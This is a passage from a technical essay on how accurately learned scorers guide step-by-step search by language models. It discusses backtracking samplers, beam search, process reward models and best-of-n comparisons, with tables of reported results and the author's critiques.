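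Retraining the scorer on what the search finds can slow the decline, because unfamiliar work becomes familiar. Shen and colleagues do something similar during training by repeatedly updating the value function on new answers as the policy changes. Each update needs reliable outcome scores for the new answers. Such scores are available for mathematics problems with known answers and for programs with good tests, but a reliable score for a new political or business strategy may take years to get.

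## Whether scoring errors must build up over many steps

The third premise of the case for a limit is that a search carries its mistakes forward. This matters most if small errors compound, so that a scorer that is nearly right at every step leads the search far astray after many steps. Rohatgi and colleagues call such compounding a folklore principle in several branches of machine learning. They worked out when it holds for a language model guided by an imperfect scorer.

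They want to sample from a target distribution, whereas beam search looks for the highest-scoring answer. An answer's probability under the target is proportional to its probability under the policy times a weight that rises with its outcome score. If acceptable answers have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, sampling from the target is like sampling from the policy and discarding every unacceptable answer. If the weight rises steeply with the score, the target can be very different from the policy.

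With the true values, a simple stepwise method samples exactly from the target. It chooses each next letter with probability proportional to the policy's probability for that letter times the value of the extended fragment.

### Two small errors

The earlier toy policy writes a, b or c with equal probability and produces an acceptable answer if it never writes c. Suppose the scorer is exact except that it overrates every fragment ending in a by a factor of 1+ε. The stepwise method should choose a with probability 1/2, but now chooses it with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε), which is 52.4 percent for ε = 0.1.

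In an answer of 100 letters, this gives about 52 a's on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice because the number typically varies by about 5 between answers. In an answer of 10,000 letters, it gives about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, and the typical variation is only 50. The excess grows in proportion to the length H and the variation in proportion to √H, so the gap between the output and the target grows in proportion to ε√H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. This distance is at least a constant times ε√H until it gets close to its maximum of 1. In this example, it is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

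However, all these answers are still acceptable, because the scorer gives zero to any fragment containing c. The error changes which acceptable answers the method writes but doesn't make any of them worse. It would matter to someone who needs the answers it makes rarer. At 10,000 letters, a particular answer with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 85,000 times rarer than it should be.

In their other example, scoring errors do lower quality. The policy writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome score is the share of 1s. With the weight they use, the target writes 1 about 73 percent of the time. The scorer runs one step late, so it gives each fragment the value it had before its last letter. These estimates are always within a factor of two of the true value, but they are identical for the two possible next letters, so the method gets no guidance and writes 1 half the time. The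 loss per letter doesn't grow with length, but its effect on the whole answer does. A typical target answer of 100 letters has 73 1s, and the unguided policy writes that many only about twice in a million attempts.

Errors build up in these examples partly because the scores are inconsistent with each other. True values are consistent, in that each fragment's value is the average over its possible extensions. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if an imperfect scorer is also consistent, the bound on the stepwise method's error no longer grows with the length. This is because such a scorer is the exact value function for a slightly different target, and the method samples from that target without further error. Scores can be made consistent by computing them from the probabilities of a second trained model, though such a scorer may be harder to train. Training a network directly to predict outcomes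 does not ensure consistency.

### A search that can step back

The late scorer still provides useful information, because its score drops one step after a bad letter. By then, however, the simple method can no longer change the letter. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum developed in 1989 for a problem in theoretical computer science.

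The partial answers form a tree, with the empty answer at the root and the complete answers at the leaves. VGB moves around this tree as follows:

1. Start at the empty answer.
2. With probability one half, stay put for this turn. This is a technical device that keeps the walk from falling into a fixed rhythm.
3. Otherwise, give each neighbouring position a weight. For adding a letter, the weight is the policy's probability for that letter times the estimated value of the extended fragment. For deleting the last letter, it is the estimated value of the current fragment. Choose a neighbour with probability proportional to its weight.
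4. Stop after a set number of turns. If the walk is at a complete answer, return it. If not, start again.

Complete answers get their outcome score in place of an estimate.

In the example with the late scorer, the walk deletes a letter it has just written 65 percent of the time if the letter is a 0, but only 41 percent of the time if it is a 1. The walk therefore removes bad letters more often than good ones, using the same scores that gave the simple method no guidance.

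VGB can reach the exact target with wrong estimates because of how it weights its moves. Each link in the tree joins a fragment to one of its extensions. The link's weight is the policy's probability of writing the extension times the extension's estimated value, and the same weight governs moves in both directions. Over a long walk, the time spent at each position is proportional to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, whose weight depends on the outcome score. Errors in the estimates therefore change how long the walk spends among unfinished fragments, but not the relative frequencies of the complete answers.

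### The cost and the conditions

The main theorem requires the outcome scores to be exact and the estimate for every partial answer to be within a factor of 1+ε of the true value. Under these conditions, VGB samples from a distribution arbitrarily close to the target after roughly H² turns, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee applies only to runs that end at a complete answer, which may be only about one in H, so getting a complete answer takes roughly H³ turns.

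The H² arises because the walk has no preferred direction. Even with perfect values, the weight of going back equals the total weight of going forward, so the walk drifts up and down the tree and needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H. Making it stay longer at complete answers reduces the total from H³ to H², which Rohatgi and colleagues think may be the minimum for methods of this kind.

Less accurate estimates make the search slower. The bound on the number of turns contains the factor (1+ε)⁴, so a scorer that may be off by a factor of two needs up to sixteen times as many turns as a perfect one. But this factor is the same for short and long answers. In the earlier thirty-step example, H³ is 27,000, while a search that scores only finished work faces more than a billion complete answers. The bound is a clear counterexample to the claim that errors must build up.

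These conditions are hard to meet, though. A scorer within a constant factor of the truth must give exactly zero to a fragment that cannot succeed, and must distinguish a fragment that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in a million. Sampling sixteen continuations is too few to do this. The conditions also require an exact score for the final outcome, which a political strategy doesn't have.

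A further theorem relaxes both conditions. It doesn't require outcome scores, and the estimates may be badly wrong in places, provided that the ratios of estimate to truth and of truth to estimate each average at most 1+ε. But the guarantee is weaker. For most answers drawn from the target, VGB's probability of writing them is lower than the target's by at most a factor proportional to H. Someone who can score finished answers can then draw a number of samples proportional to H, keep the best, and do nearly as well as the target. The bound on the number of turns grows with the fifth power of H, although Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to make it tight.

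The average in this theorem is over partial answers drawn from the target. A scorer usually learns from answers drawn from the policy, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that accuracy on those is not enough. In their example, only answers whose first half is all zeros have any value. The policy almost never produces that first half, so a scorer can be useless at judging what should follow it and still have a tiny average error on the policy's answers.

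A small absolute error is not enough either. Suppose only one 40-letter string of 0s and 1s is acceptable. A correct first half has a value of about one in a million, so a scorer that gives it zero is off by only about a millionth. But the search then has to find that first half by luck. A small mean squared error in the logarithm of the value is also not enough, even if the error is small on both the policy's answers and the target's.

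These negative results support the optimist, because they concern the kinds of accuracy that ordinary training tends to provide. If nobody has found the target plan, nobody can check in advance whether the scorer is accurate on fragments of it. But these are worst-case results. Although they show that a low average error does not guarantee success, a scorer that has learned general rules might still judge unfamiliar fragments well.

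Rohatgi and colleagues offer a partial fix for cases where the policy's overall success rate is known and every estimate's absolute error is small compared with that rate. Adding a small multiple of the rate to every score is then enough to satisfy the average condition. This keeps a promising fragment from receiving a score of zero.

### Tests of VGB

The experiments used small problems and trained scorers. In the task with a, b and c, VGB stayed closer to the target than the simple method, and its advantage grew as the answers lengthened from five letters to ten. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when the scorer had plenty of training data, but possibly much faster when it had little.

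Another task reproduced the late scorer with a trained network. The right choice at certain positions depended on a pattern that was hard to learn, but the next position made it obvious whether the choice had been right. For much of training, the network therefore detected mistakes one step late. Except in the earliest stages of training, VGB found acceptable answers faster than the simple method, in both steps and running time. This task technically violates the theorem's conditions, so VGB can work outside them.

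In the most informative test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model to write balanced strings of brackets. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, and they had it complete a string that began with sixteen round ones. They trained the scorer on 10,000 completions of that string. The table compares 3,000 completions from each method, and no method had access to the outcome score. In the best-of-n rows, the method chooses the highest-scoring of n candidates for each token.

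| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Simple stepwise method | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 4 per token | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Best of 8 per token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 per token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Stepping back raised accuracy from 58 to 93 percent with the same scorer. The version with momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, did slightly better with a fifth of the steps. But picking the best of eight candidate tokens was just as accurate, so VGB's advantage over it was mainly that its outputs were more varied. Increasing the candidates from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy by about five points, and the method then produced only one distinct correct answer, over and over.

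The scores also revealed mistakes early. In a string where the simple method was correct about half the time, its first mistake often came between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens, and the average score fell soon afterwards. A search could therefore abandon many bad answers well before finishing them.

The results with larger models were less striking. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, wrote short Python test cases, with the outcome score available at the end. VGB matched the right distribution of test lengths more closely than the simple method did, and the two did about equally well on two other measures. In related experiments, VGB was also more accurate than the simple method when the scorer used information from all the tokens so far, but not when it used only the model's internal state at the last token. No answer in these experiments was longer than about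 50 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning that runs for thousands.

### Extending the method to images and robot paths

A year later, Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extended the method to models that generate images or robot trajectories. These models start from random noise and remove it in stages, so a partly finished output is a noisy version of the whole. To step back, their method, CS-VGB, adds noise again and then removes it in a different way. (Jeon had already worked on a version for language models that fill in masked words in any order.)

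As in the main result, if the final score is exact and the noise-adding steps correctly mirror the noise-removing steps, the finished outputs follow the target distribution no matter how inaccurate the intermediate scores are. With a rule that makes the process tend to keep moving in the same direction, the expected number of updates before the first finished output grows only linearly with the number of stages.

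Jeon and Tao also point out that the method does not remove the error caused by an inexact match between the two kinds of step, which can make the outputs settle on the wrong distribution. Their guarantee on speed assumes that no output has a final score of zero, and it weakens as the lowest possible score gets smaller, so the guarantee is least useful when nearly all outputs are worthless and a few are excellent.

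CS-VGB was the only scorer-guided method tested that recovered the target in problems where the right answer could be calculated. A practical search built on the same framework generated images and planned paths for several robots. Its results kept improving with more computation, and the image scores rose beyond the point where methods that only remove noise had levelled off. This is evidence against an early stall, at least for tasks with a final score that a program can compute.

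### Why selection is different from sampling

VGB sometimes moves to a low-scoring fragment because it samples in proportion to the scores. Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring fragments, and it can fail even with exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with strings of 0s and 1s. A string that starts with 1 always gets a small reward. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its second half is all 0s and no reward otherwise.

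For strings of 20 letters, the small reward is 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns the full reward once in 1,024 attempts, so its average value is half that of a string starting with 1. A beam search that keeps up to 512 fragments therefore drops every fragment starting with 0 before reaching the second half and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling from the target gives an average reward of at least a third.

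The scores in this example contain no error. Beam search fails because it ranks fragments by their average value. With the optimal value function, it would succeed even if it kept only one fragment. Some failures of stepwise search are therefore not evidence about noisy scoring, and a more accurate scorer of the usual kind would not fix them.

### How many candidates a noisy scorer can handle

The number of candidates matters as well as the number of steps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single selection among n candidates, where one is right and the rest are equally wrong, each worse by Δ. Each score contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ. Any one wrong candidate is unlikely to get a very lucky score, but among many, one probably will. The highest noise term among the n−1 wrong candidates averages about σ√(2 log(n−1)).

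The luckiest wrong candidate catches up with the right one when this quantity equals Δ. Solving for n gives the number of candidates that Dalal and colleagues consider useful:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This is about 3 when Δ/σ is 1, about 8 when it is 2, about 91 when it is 3, and nearly 3,000 when it is 4. Small improvements in the scorer therefore allow much larger searches.

They compared two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The first was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Each model scored its own reasoning this way, with more predictable text scoring better. The second was Math-Shepherd, a PRM with seven billion parameters. A beam search of width k kept k fragments and generated k continuations of each, so at width 4 it chose among up to sixteen candidates at every step. At width 1 there was no selection,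 so the two width-1 columns below differ only by chance.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

All three models improved with the PRM, but with perplexity Qwen stayed the same and the other two got worse. Those losses are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The difference between the scorers is more convincing, because it appears in every model and only the scorer changed. This suggests that a search can stall with one scorer and make progress with another.

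The experiments don't test the formula itself, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, which are hard to observe, and instead inferred the useful width from the results. They also did not find the width at which the PRM search stops improving. Width 4 already took about a week on one graphics processor for each subject and random seed, so they did not try wider searches.

### Whether a wider search does harm

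Dalal and colleagues claim that searching beyond the number in the formula makes results worse, but this doesn't follow from their model. If the noise is independent and equally large for every candidate, better candidates are always more likely to get the top score, so the top-scored candidate is never worse on average than one chosen at random. The earlier simple model also gives a positive expected gain, 1.42ρ per round, for any scorer better than chance.

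For example, if Δ/σ is 2, the formula allows about eight candidates. With eight, the right candidate gets the top score about 71 percent of the time. With a hundred, 99 of them wrong, it still does so about 32 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a random choice. The probability falls because the model assumes that every added candidate is wrong, whereas a real policy keeps producing right ones too. If half its candidates are right and Δ/σ is only 1, the top-scored candidate is right 70 percent of the time with three candidates, the most the formula allows, and 86 percent with sixteen.

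Dalal and colleagues partly accept this. They call their number a lower bound on the safe width and say that search may still help beyond it, but they also say that exceeding it "actively degrades performance". The formula is more useful for estimating how large a pool a scorer can search for one right candidate. At the pool sizes it gives for Δ/σ of 1, 2 and 3, the scorer finds that candidate 63, 71 and 69 percent of the time.

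The losses of Llama and Mistral, if they are real, therefore need another explanation. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly without selection and wrongly at width 4, and found that the wrong reasoning consistently had the better score. They attribute this to noise. But a search that picks high scores will end with high scores whether it is right or wrong, so the finding doesn't identify the cause. They also argue that the noise must be independent because the model generates and scores each candidate separately, but the scorer can still make the same mistake about similar candidates. A fixed error of this kind, such as a preference for predictable but wrong reasoning, is the more likely explanation.

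They also found signs of a weak scorer. In 44 percent of 2,770 selections, the scores of the two best candidates were less than 0.1 apart. In one biology question, the search chose a wrong path that scored 0.009 better than the right one. Choosing between such close scores is almost random, which can explain why a search gains nothing but not why it would do worse than random.

The optimist can still use the model to show how errors build up even when selection does no harm. Suppose a search must pick the one right step from 91 candidates thirty times in a row, without going back. If the scorer's accuracy, Δ/σ, is 3, the search finds each step 69 percent of the time and gets all thirty right about once in 70,000 attempts. If Δ/σ is 5.2, it finds each step about 99 percent of the time, and about three attempts in four succeed. Less than doubling the scorer's accuracy therefore turns near-certain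 failure into likely success, provided the accuracy stays at that level through all thirty steps.

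## What happens when learned scorers guide step-by-step search

Most experiments on learned scorers compare a stepwise search with a method that finishes several answers and then chooses among them. The result depends partly on how success is measured. Accuracy is the share of problems where the chosen answer is correct. Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share where at least one of k finished answers is correct, whether or not anyone could tell which one.

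### A lead that disappears at larger budgets

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran beam search with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and harder problems from MATH, which has five difficulty levels. They trained two kinds of scorer. The value model learned from the policy's own solutions to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a correct answer, and the PRM learned from step labels in the public Math-Shepherd dataset. At every step, the search generated eight candidates for each path it kept.

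They compared this with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions from the policy, DeepSeekMath. The table shows the search's coverage on MATH minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, when both methods produced the same number of finished solutions. In the last column, the training data for both the policy and the scorer excluded level 5 problems.

| Scorer and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, unseen |
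|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search wins at every difficulty level with one finished solution but loses at all of them with 32, and the losses are mostly larger on harder problems. With 32 solutions on GSM8K, it lost by about 10 points using the value model and about 5 using the PRM.

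Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions favours the search, which writes roughly eight times as much text because it discards seven of every eight candidates. That extra text explains some of its lead when each method produces one solution. With 32 solutions each, the search loses despite writing more text.

Repeated sampling, however, does better on coverage. The 32 solutions from a beam search may all descend from the same early step, so a mistake in that step would make them all wrong, while 32 separate samples can fail in different ways. Coverage is the right measure when finished work can be checked reliably, as in theorem proving. No such check exists for a political strategy, so one good strategy among 31 bad ones would be of little use, because it would be hard to identify.

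Yu and colleagues traced the failures by completing each fragment four times for GSM8K and sixteen times for MATH, and counting it as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. When the value model chose 8 of 64 candidates to keep, between 77 and 89 percent of failures happened because it discarded every valid fragment, and the rest happened because the policy generated no valid fragment at some step. Raising the number of candidates at the first step to as many as 256 gave the scorer more valid fragments to choose from, but the scorer's success rate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

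These percentages may overstate how many failures the scorer causes. Suppose all 64 fragments for a MATH problem are equally good, and each leads to a correct answer once in a hundred attempts on average. With sixteen attempts each, about nine or ten fragments will count as valid by luck. If the search keeps eight fragments, there is about a 28 percent chance that none of them will be among the valid ones. The method would then record a scoring failure, even though no other choice of fragments would have been better. This error is worst on hard problems, where correct answers are rare.

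### Comparisons with best-of-n

Best-of-n is a harder baseline for guided search to beat than a single sample because it also uses the scorer, though only on finished answers. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested guided tree search and best-of-n on 23 mathematics benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and the PRM its developers had released for it as the scorer.

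| Method | Average accuracy | Text generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote among 8 answers, no scorer | 71.4% | 1.0 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Beam search and MCTS did not differ significantly in accuracy from best-of-8, but they generated far more text. Choosing the best of six candidates at each step used less compute than best-of-8 and was 1.1 points less accurate, a small but statistically significant difference. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial answer in the tree, did badly largely because it kept switching between partial answers. On average, it finished only 53 percent of its answers.

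The MCTS result depends heavily on one benchmark, the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, where MCTS scored 31.7 percent and best-of-8 scored 74.0. Without that benchmark, MCTS averages 73.0 percent and best-of-8 averages 72.6. MCTS also relied least on scores for partial work. It completed each new fragment and used the PRM's score for the finished answer, so its results are weak evidence of whether a PRM can judge fragments.

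The policy's coverage with eight answers was 79.8 percent, about seven points above the accuracy of best-of-8. On about 7 percent of problems, then, at least one of the eight answers was correct but the PRM scored a wrong one higher. Cinquin and colleagues take this as evidence that the PRM estimates the value of intermediate steps poorly. But best-of-8 chooses among finished answers, so the gap is direct evidence only of errors in scoring finished answers. The PRM also added little, since a majority vote without any scorer was only 1.3 points less accurate than best-of-8.

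Lucky guesses account for some of the gap. Eight random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a scorer is not necessarily wrong to reject a lucky guess backed by bad reasoning. The gap was 16 points on the multiple-choice MMLU questions, but only 4 on MATH and 1 on GSM8K. Lucky guesses explain less of the 13-point gap on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems.

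Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) guided two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They tested each model on four mathematics benchmarks with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel candidates. Ordinary PRM-guided beam search was less accurate than best-of-n in nine of the sixteen comparisons, more accurate in five and equal in two. With Phi-3.5-mini and 64 candidates, beam search was more accurate on all four benchmarks. A larger budget therefore doesn't always make guided search less accurate than best-of-n.

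Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that the policy mattered too. On MATH, beam search reached 73 percent with Qwen2.5-3B, against 65 percent for the better of two best-of-n methods. With Llama3.1-8B, beam search reached 56 percent, against 62 percent for the better best-of-n method. The PRM in their main experiments was built on a Qwen model, so it may have suited Qwen's way of writing solutions better. This would fit the earlier point that a scorer may misjudge how a different policy would continue from the same fragment.

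### Where in an answer the scores are weakest

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the PRM's score at each step and whether the answer turned out to be correct. It rose from about 0.37 ten steps before the end to about 0.5 near the end. The scores therefore became more reliable as the answer neared completion. They describe this as reliability that degrades with reasoning depth, but they counted the steps backwards from the end, so this is not the decline that the optimist needs.

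The lower correlation comes partly from scoring errors and partly from uncertainty that even a perfect scorer couldn't remove, because early fragments leave more of the result to chance.

*PRM-BAS* (2025) reports the same trend for problems that combine text and images. Its PRM had a higher training loss on early steps, where it had little context to judge from. The search therefore begins with a wide beam and narrows it by a fixed number of paths per step until it reaches a minimum. This lets a good partial solution survive the early steps, when the scorer is most likely to be wrong, even if its score isn't among the highest.

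PRM-guided search helps less on long chains of thought, in which a reasoning model tries approaches and corrects itself. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently outperform methods without a PRM on such chains. They attribute this to a decline in expected step quality, either from the start or after an initial rise to a peak. Their remedy stops the search at the peak, which it detects from z-scores, the number of standard deviations between a PRM score and the average of nearby scores. On several mathematics benchmarks and with models of different sizes, the early-stopping search outperformed both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM.

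This is close to a direct observation of a stall, because steps get worse when the guided search continues past the peak. The scorer could be becoming less reliable, or the policy's later steps could be worse on average. Either would supply the missing premise in the argument for a limit. But the scores still contain enough information to locate the peak, and a search that can detect a stall could go back to an earlier point and try another route.

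Poor training labels are another possible cause. *Beyond the First Error* notes that existing labelling methods assume every step after the first mistake is wrong, although a reasoning model may later correct the mistake. It uses a language model to label whether each error continues into later steps or stops, and trains a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million examples. This PRM guided search better than earlier open-source PRMs, which suggests that better labels can fix part of the weakness on long chains.

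### Unfamiliar problems and rare answers

For a long search, the most important decline in a scorer's accuracy would be on work unlike its training data. Cinquin and colleagues found that the PRM's scores correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks it had trained on, than on the others. About 30 steps before the end of an answer, both correlations were similarly low. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, leaving level 5 out of the training data increased the value model's loss at 32 solutions from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The PRM's loss rose only slightly, from 37.8 to 39.1.

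The problems in these tests were unfamiliar, but a search can also produce unusual answers to a familiar problem. Li and colleagues looked for this effect by drawing more samples. As the number of samples grew, best-of-n more often replaced a correct choice with an incorrect one. The highest-scoring wrong answers were usually rare, appearing fewer than five times among all the samples for a problem. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models train mostly on a narrow range of answers and misjudge the unusual ones that only a large sample contains.

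The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Changes from correct to incorrect answers don't by themselves show a net loss in accuracy, because other answers change from incorrect to correct, and accuracy in repeated sampling typically levels off rather than collapsing. Also, if most wrong answers are rare, a scorer with no bias towards rare answers would still often pick a rare wrong one.

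The variety of the model's outputs had a clearer effect. As Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which increases variety, best-of-n accuracy fell steadily. Coverage stayed about the same until the temperature passed 0.9, so up to that point correct answers were still available, but the scorer chose them less often. MCTS worked best with five branches at each node and a depth of only three to five steps. A search that has to explore widely to find something new may therefore make its scorer less reliable.

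The scorer was still useful where the policy was weakest. On easy problems, majority voting beat best-of-n, presumably because most samples were right and departing from the majority answer could only introduce errors. On the hardest problems, which the policy solved at most once in ten attempts, best-of-n beat voting, since a scorer can pick out some correct answers that are too rare to win a vote.

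Li and colleagues then built a search that scores only complete solutions. In each round, it generates solutions, groups them by final answer and adds up the scores in each group, so a rare wrong answer can't win because of one mistakenly high score. It then takes high-scoring solutions from the leading groups and starts the next round from their opening steps. On MATH, this method reached 76 percent with Qwen2.5-3B and 67 percent with Llama3.1-8B, beating both beam search and best-of-n. Because it selects over several rounds without scoring partial solutions, the first premise of the case for a limit doesn't hold for it.

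### Trusting the scorer less

The simplest way to reduce the harm from bad scores is to follow them less closely. Yu and colleagues replaced the rule of keeping the eight highest-scoring fragments with random selection weighted by score. At their highest temperature, the weights are nearly equal. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best fragment is only about 10 percent more likely to be chosen than the worst. This nearly random selection kept at least one valid fragment more often than the original rule, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on problems whose level was missing from the training data.

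A scorer can be better than chance on average and still do worse than random selection by this measure. If it overrates one mistaken approach, the eight candidates it scores highest may all be variations of that approach, while eight chosen at random are likely to differ from one another. This pattern indicates a fixed error, since independent noise would not favour the same mistake eight times.

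Yu and colleagues also tried completing each fragment once and scoring the finished solution with the same value model. Selecting by that score alone raised the rate of keeping a valid fragment by 1.7 to 6.0 points. The gain may have little to do with finished work being easier to judge, because relying on a single completion also makes the choice more random, and almost random selection gained more on the MATH problems.

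Joo and Klabjan's maximin search includes variety in its selection rule. It adds up the scores of the fragments to be kept and subtracts a penalty for similarity. The penalty is B·√S, where B is an estimate of how wrong the scorer may be and S is the sum of the similarities between all ordered pairs of kept fragments, including each with itself. For eight nearly identical fragments, S is about 64 and the penalty is about 8B. For eight unrelated ones, S is about 8 and the penalty is about 2.8B. The formula comes from assuming that the scorer makes similar errors on similar fragments and preparing for the worst such error.

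Maximin search had the best or equal best accuracy in 14 of the 16 comparisons and added less than one percent to the running time. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17 to 35 percent over ordinary PRM-guided search, but these are relative gains, inflated by two benchmarks of 30 very hard problems each. An increase from 8.9 to 16.7 percent correct, for example, is a gain of 88 percent. The average improvement was about 2 percentage points, and the average lead over best-of-n was about 1.4 points. The method recovers some of the accuracy lost to the scorer's errors, but it doesn't greatly improve what small models can do.

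They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. At a moderate noise level, ordinary guided search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy, while maximin search lost 1.4 percent. The same scores can therefore lead to much better or worse search results, depending on the selection rule.

A scorer could also indicate when to trust its scores. Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, propose BetaPRM, which predicts a step's chance of success and how reliable that prediction is. It learns from sampled continuations and represents its estimate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two fragments might both have an estimated success rate of 0.5, but a narrow curve means the rate is probably close to 0.5, while a wide one means it could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

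A search could use this information to keep uncertain fragments longer or sample more continuations from them, and use less computation where the scorer is confident. This would help most with errors that are reflected in the scorer's uncertainty. If the scorer gave an unfamiliar kind of mistake a high score and a narrow curve, the search would have no indication that the score was wrong.

### A small value model guiding a search agent

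Wang and colleagues' value-guided search has also worked outside mathematics. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly querying a collection of documents. Its tasks include finding an entity that satisfies several conditions and writing reports from scattered medical findings. Databricks trained the agent from an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and used a much smaller model with four billion parameters as the scorer.

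The scorer learned to predict success from fragments of the trained agent's attempts, each labelled with the attempt's final result. At each step of a search, the agent generates two candidates and keeps the one with the higher predicted chance of success. A step may be a query, a summary or the final answer. Several such searches run in parallel, and the system combines their answers by a weighted vote or takes the highest-scoring one.

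Databricks found that the small scorer could steer the agent towards better results, though the size of the improvement depended on the task. A simpler method that waits for finished answers brought more general gains, helping across the whole set of tasks. The agent wrote several complete answers in parallel, then read them all and produced a final one, with access to the search tool. On questions about internal company notes, the final answer was better than any of the five attempts it drew on in 23.7 percent of cases.

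KARL's guided search avoids several of the problems seen in mathematics. Each step offers only two candidates, so a rare scoring error has few chances to affect the choice. Each search keeps a single path, the setup in which Yu and colleagues found an advantage for guidance. The parallel searches don't compete for places in one beam, so an overrated mistake in one can't displace the paths of the others. The retrieved documents may also help, because they provide evidence, before an attempt is finished, about whether the agent is finding what it needs.

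Choosing between just two candidates at each step can still change the output substantially over many steps. The KL bound for one such choice is log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats. Attempts at KARL's biomedical tasks could run to fifty steps during training, and fifty choices raise the bound to about 9.7 nats, slightly more than in the earlier example with eight candidates at each of eight steps.

### What small models can show

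Yu, Cinquin, Li, Joo and their respective colleagues each tested guided search on open models with at most eight billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. Dalal and colleagues used models of the same size. *KARL*'s agent also started from an open model, and the paper used frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI only as comparisons. The scorers were often weak too. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data they used for their PRM, and did not test whether a larger scorer or more training data would help.

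A stronger policy could improve these results even with the same scorer. In Joo and Klabjan's analysis, a weak policy produces few good fragments and many bad ones, so there are more chances for a bad one to get a high score by luck. Suppose good fragments are better than bad ones by twice the standard deviation of the scoring noise. The highest-scoring of sixteen candidates is then good 59 percent of the time if one candidate is good, and 99 percent of the time if eight are. Small models' failures on hard problems may therefore disappear when a stronger model attempts the same problems, but they could return on problems that are hard for the stronger model. On the optimist's account, searching for extreme plans would be one of those problems.

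The tests were also short. Finished solutions in the best-of-8 experiment by Cinquin and colleagues averaged about ten steps, and Yu and colleagues stopped their MATH searches at thirty. In the earlier simple model, a scorer whose correlation starts at 0.9 and falls by a fifth each round gains 5.7 in ten rounds, while one that stays at 0.3 gains 4.3. A ten-step test would therefore favour the first scorer, even though its search is about to stall.

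## Whether running the work gives a dependable measure of progress

When the work is a program, a formal proof or a machine-learning experiment, a search can use the results of running it instead of a learned scorer's prediction. A stopwatch or a test suite isn't necessarily less accurate on unfamiliar work, so the gains in the simple model could keep adding up.

Running a draft doesn't show how much it could be improved, so the search still has to guess which current drafts will lead to the best later ones. Suppose one program takes 30 minutes and can't be improved, while another takes 32 minutes but could be tuned to take 15. A search that keeps only the fastest program discards the second one, even though both times were measured exactly. Keeping several drafts reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

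### Letting models run machine-learning experiments

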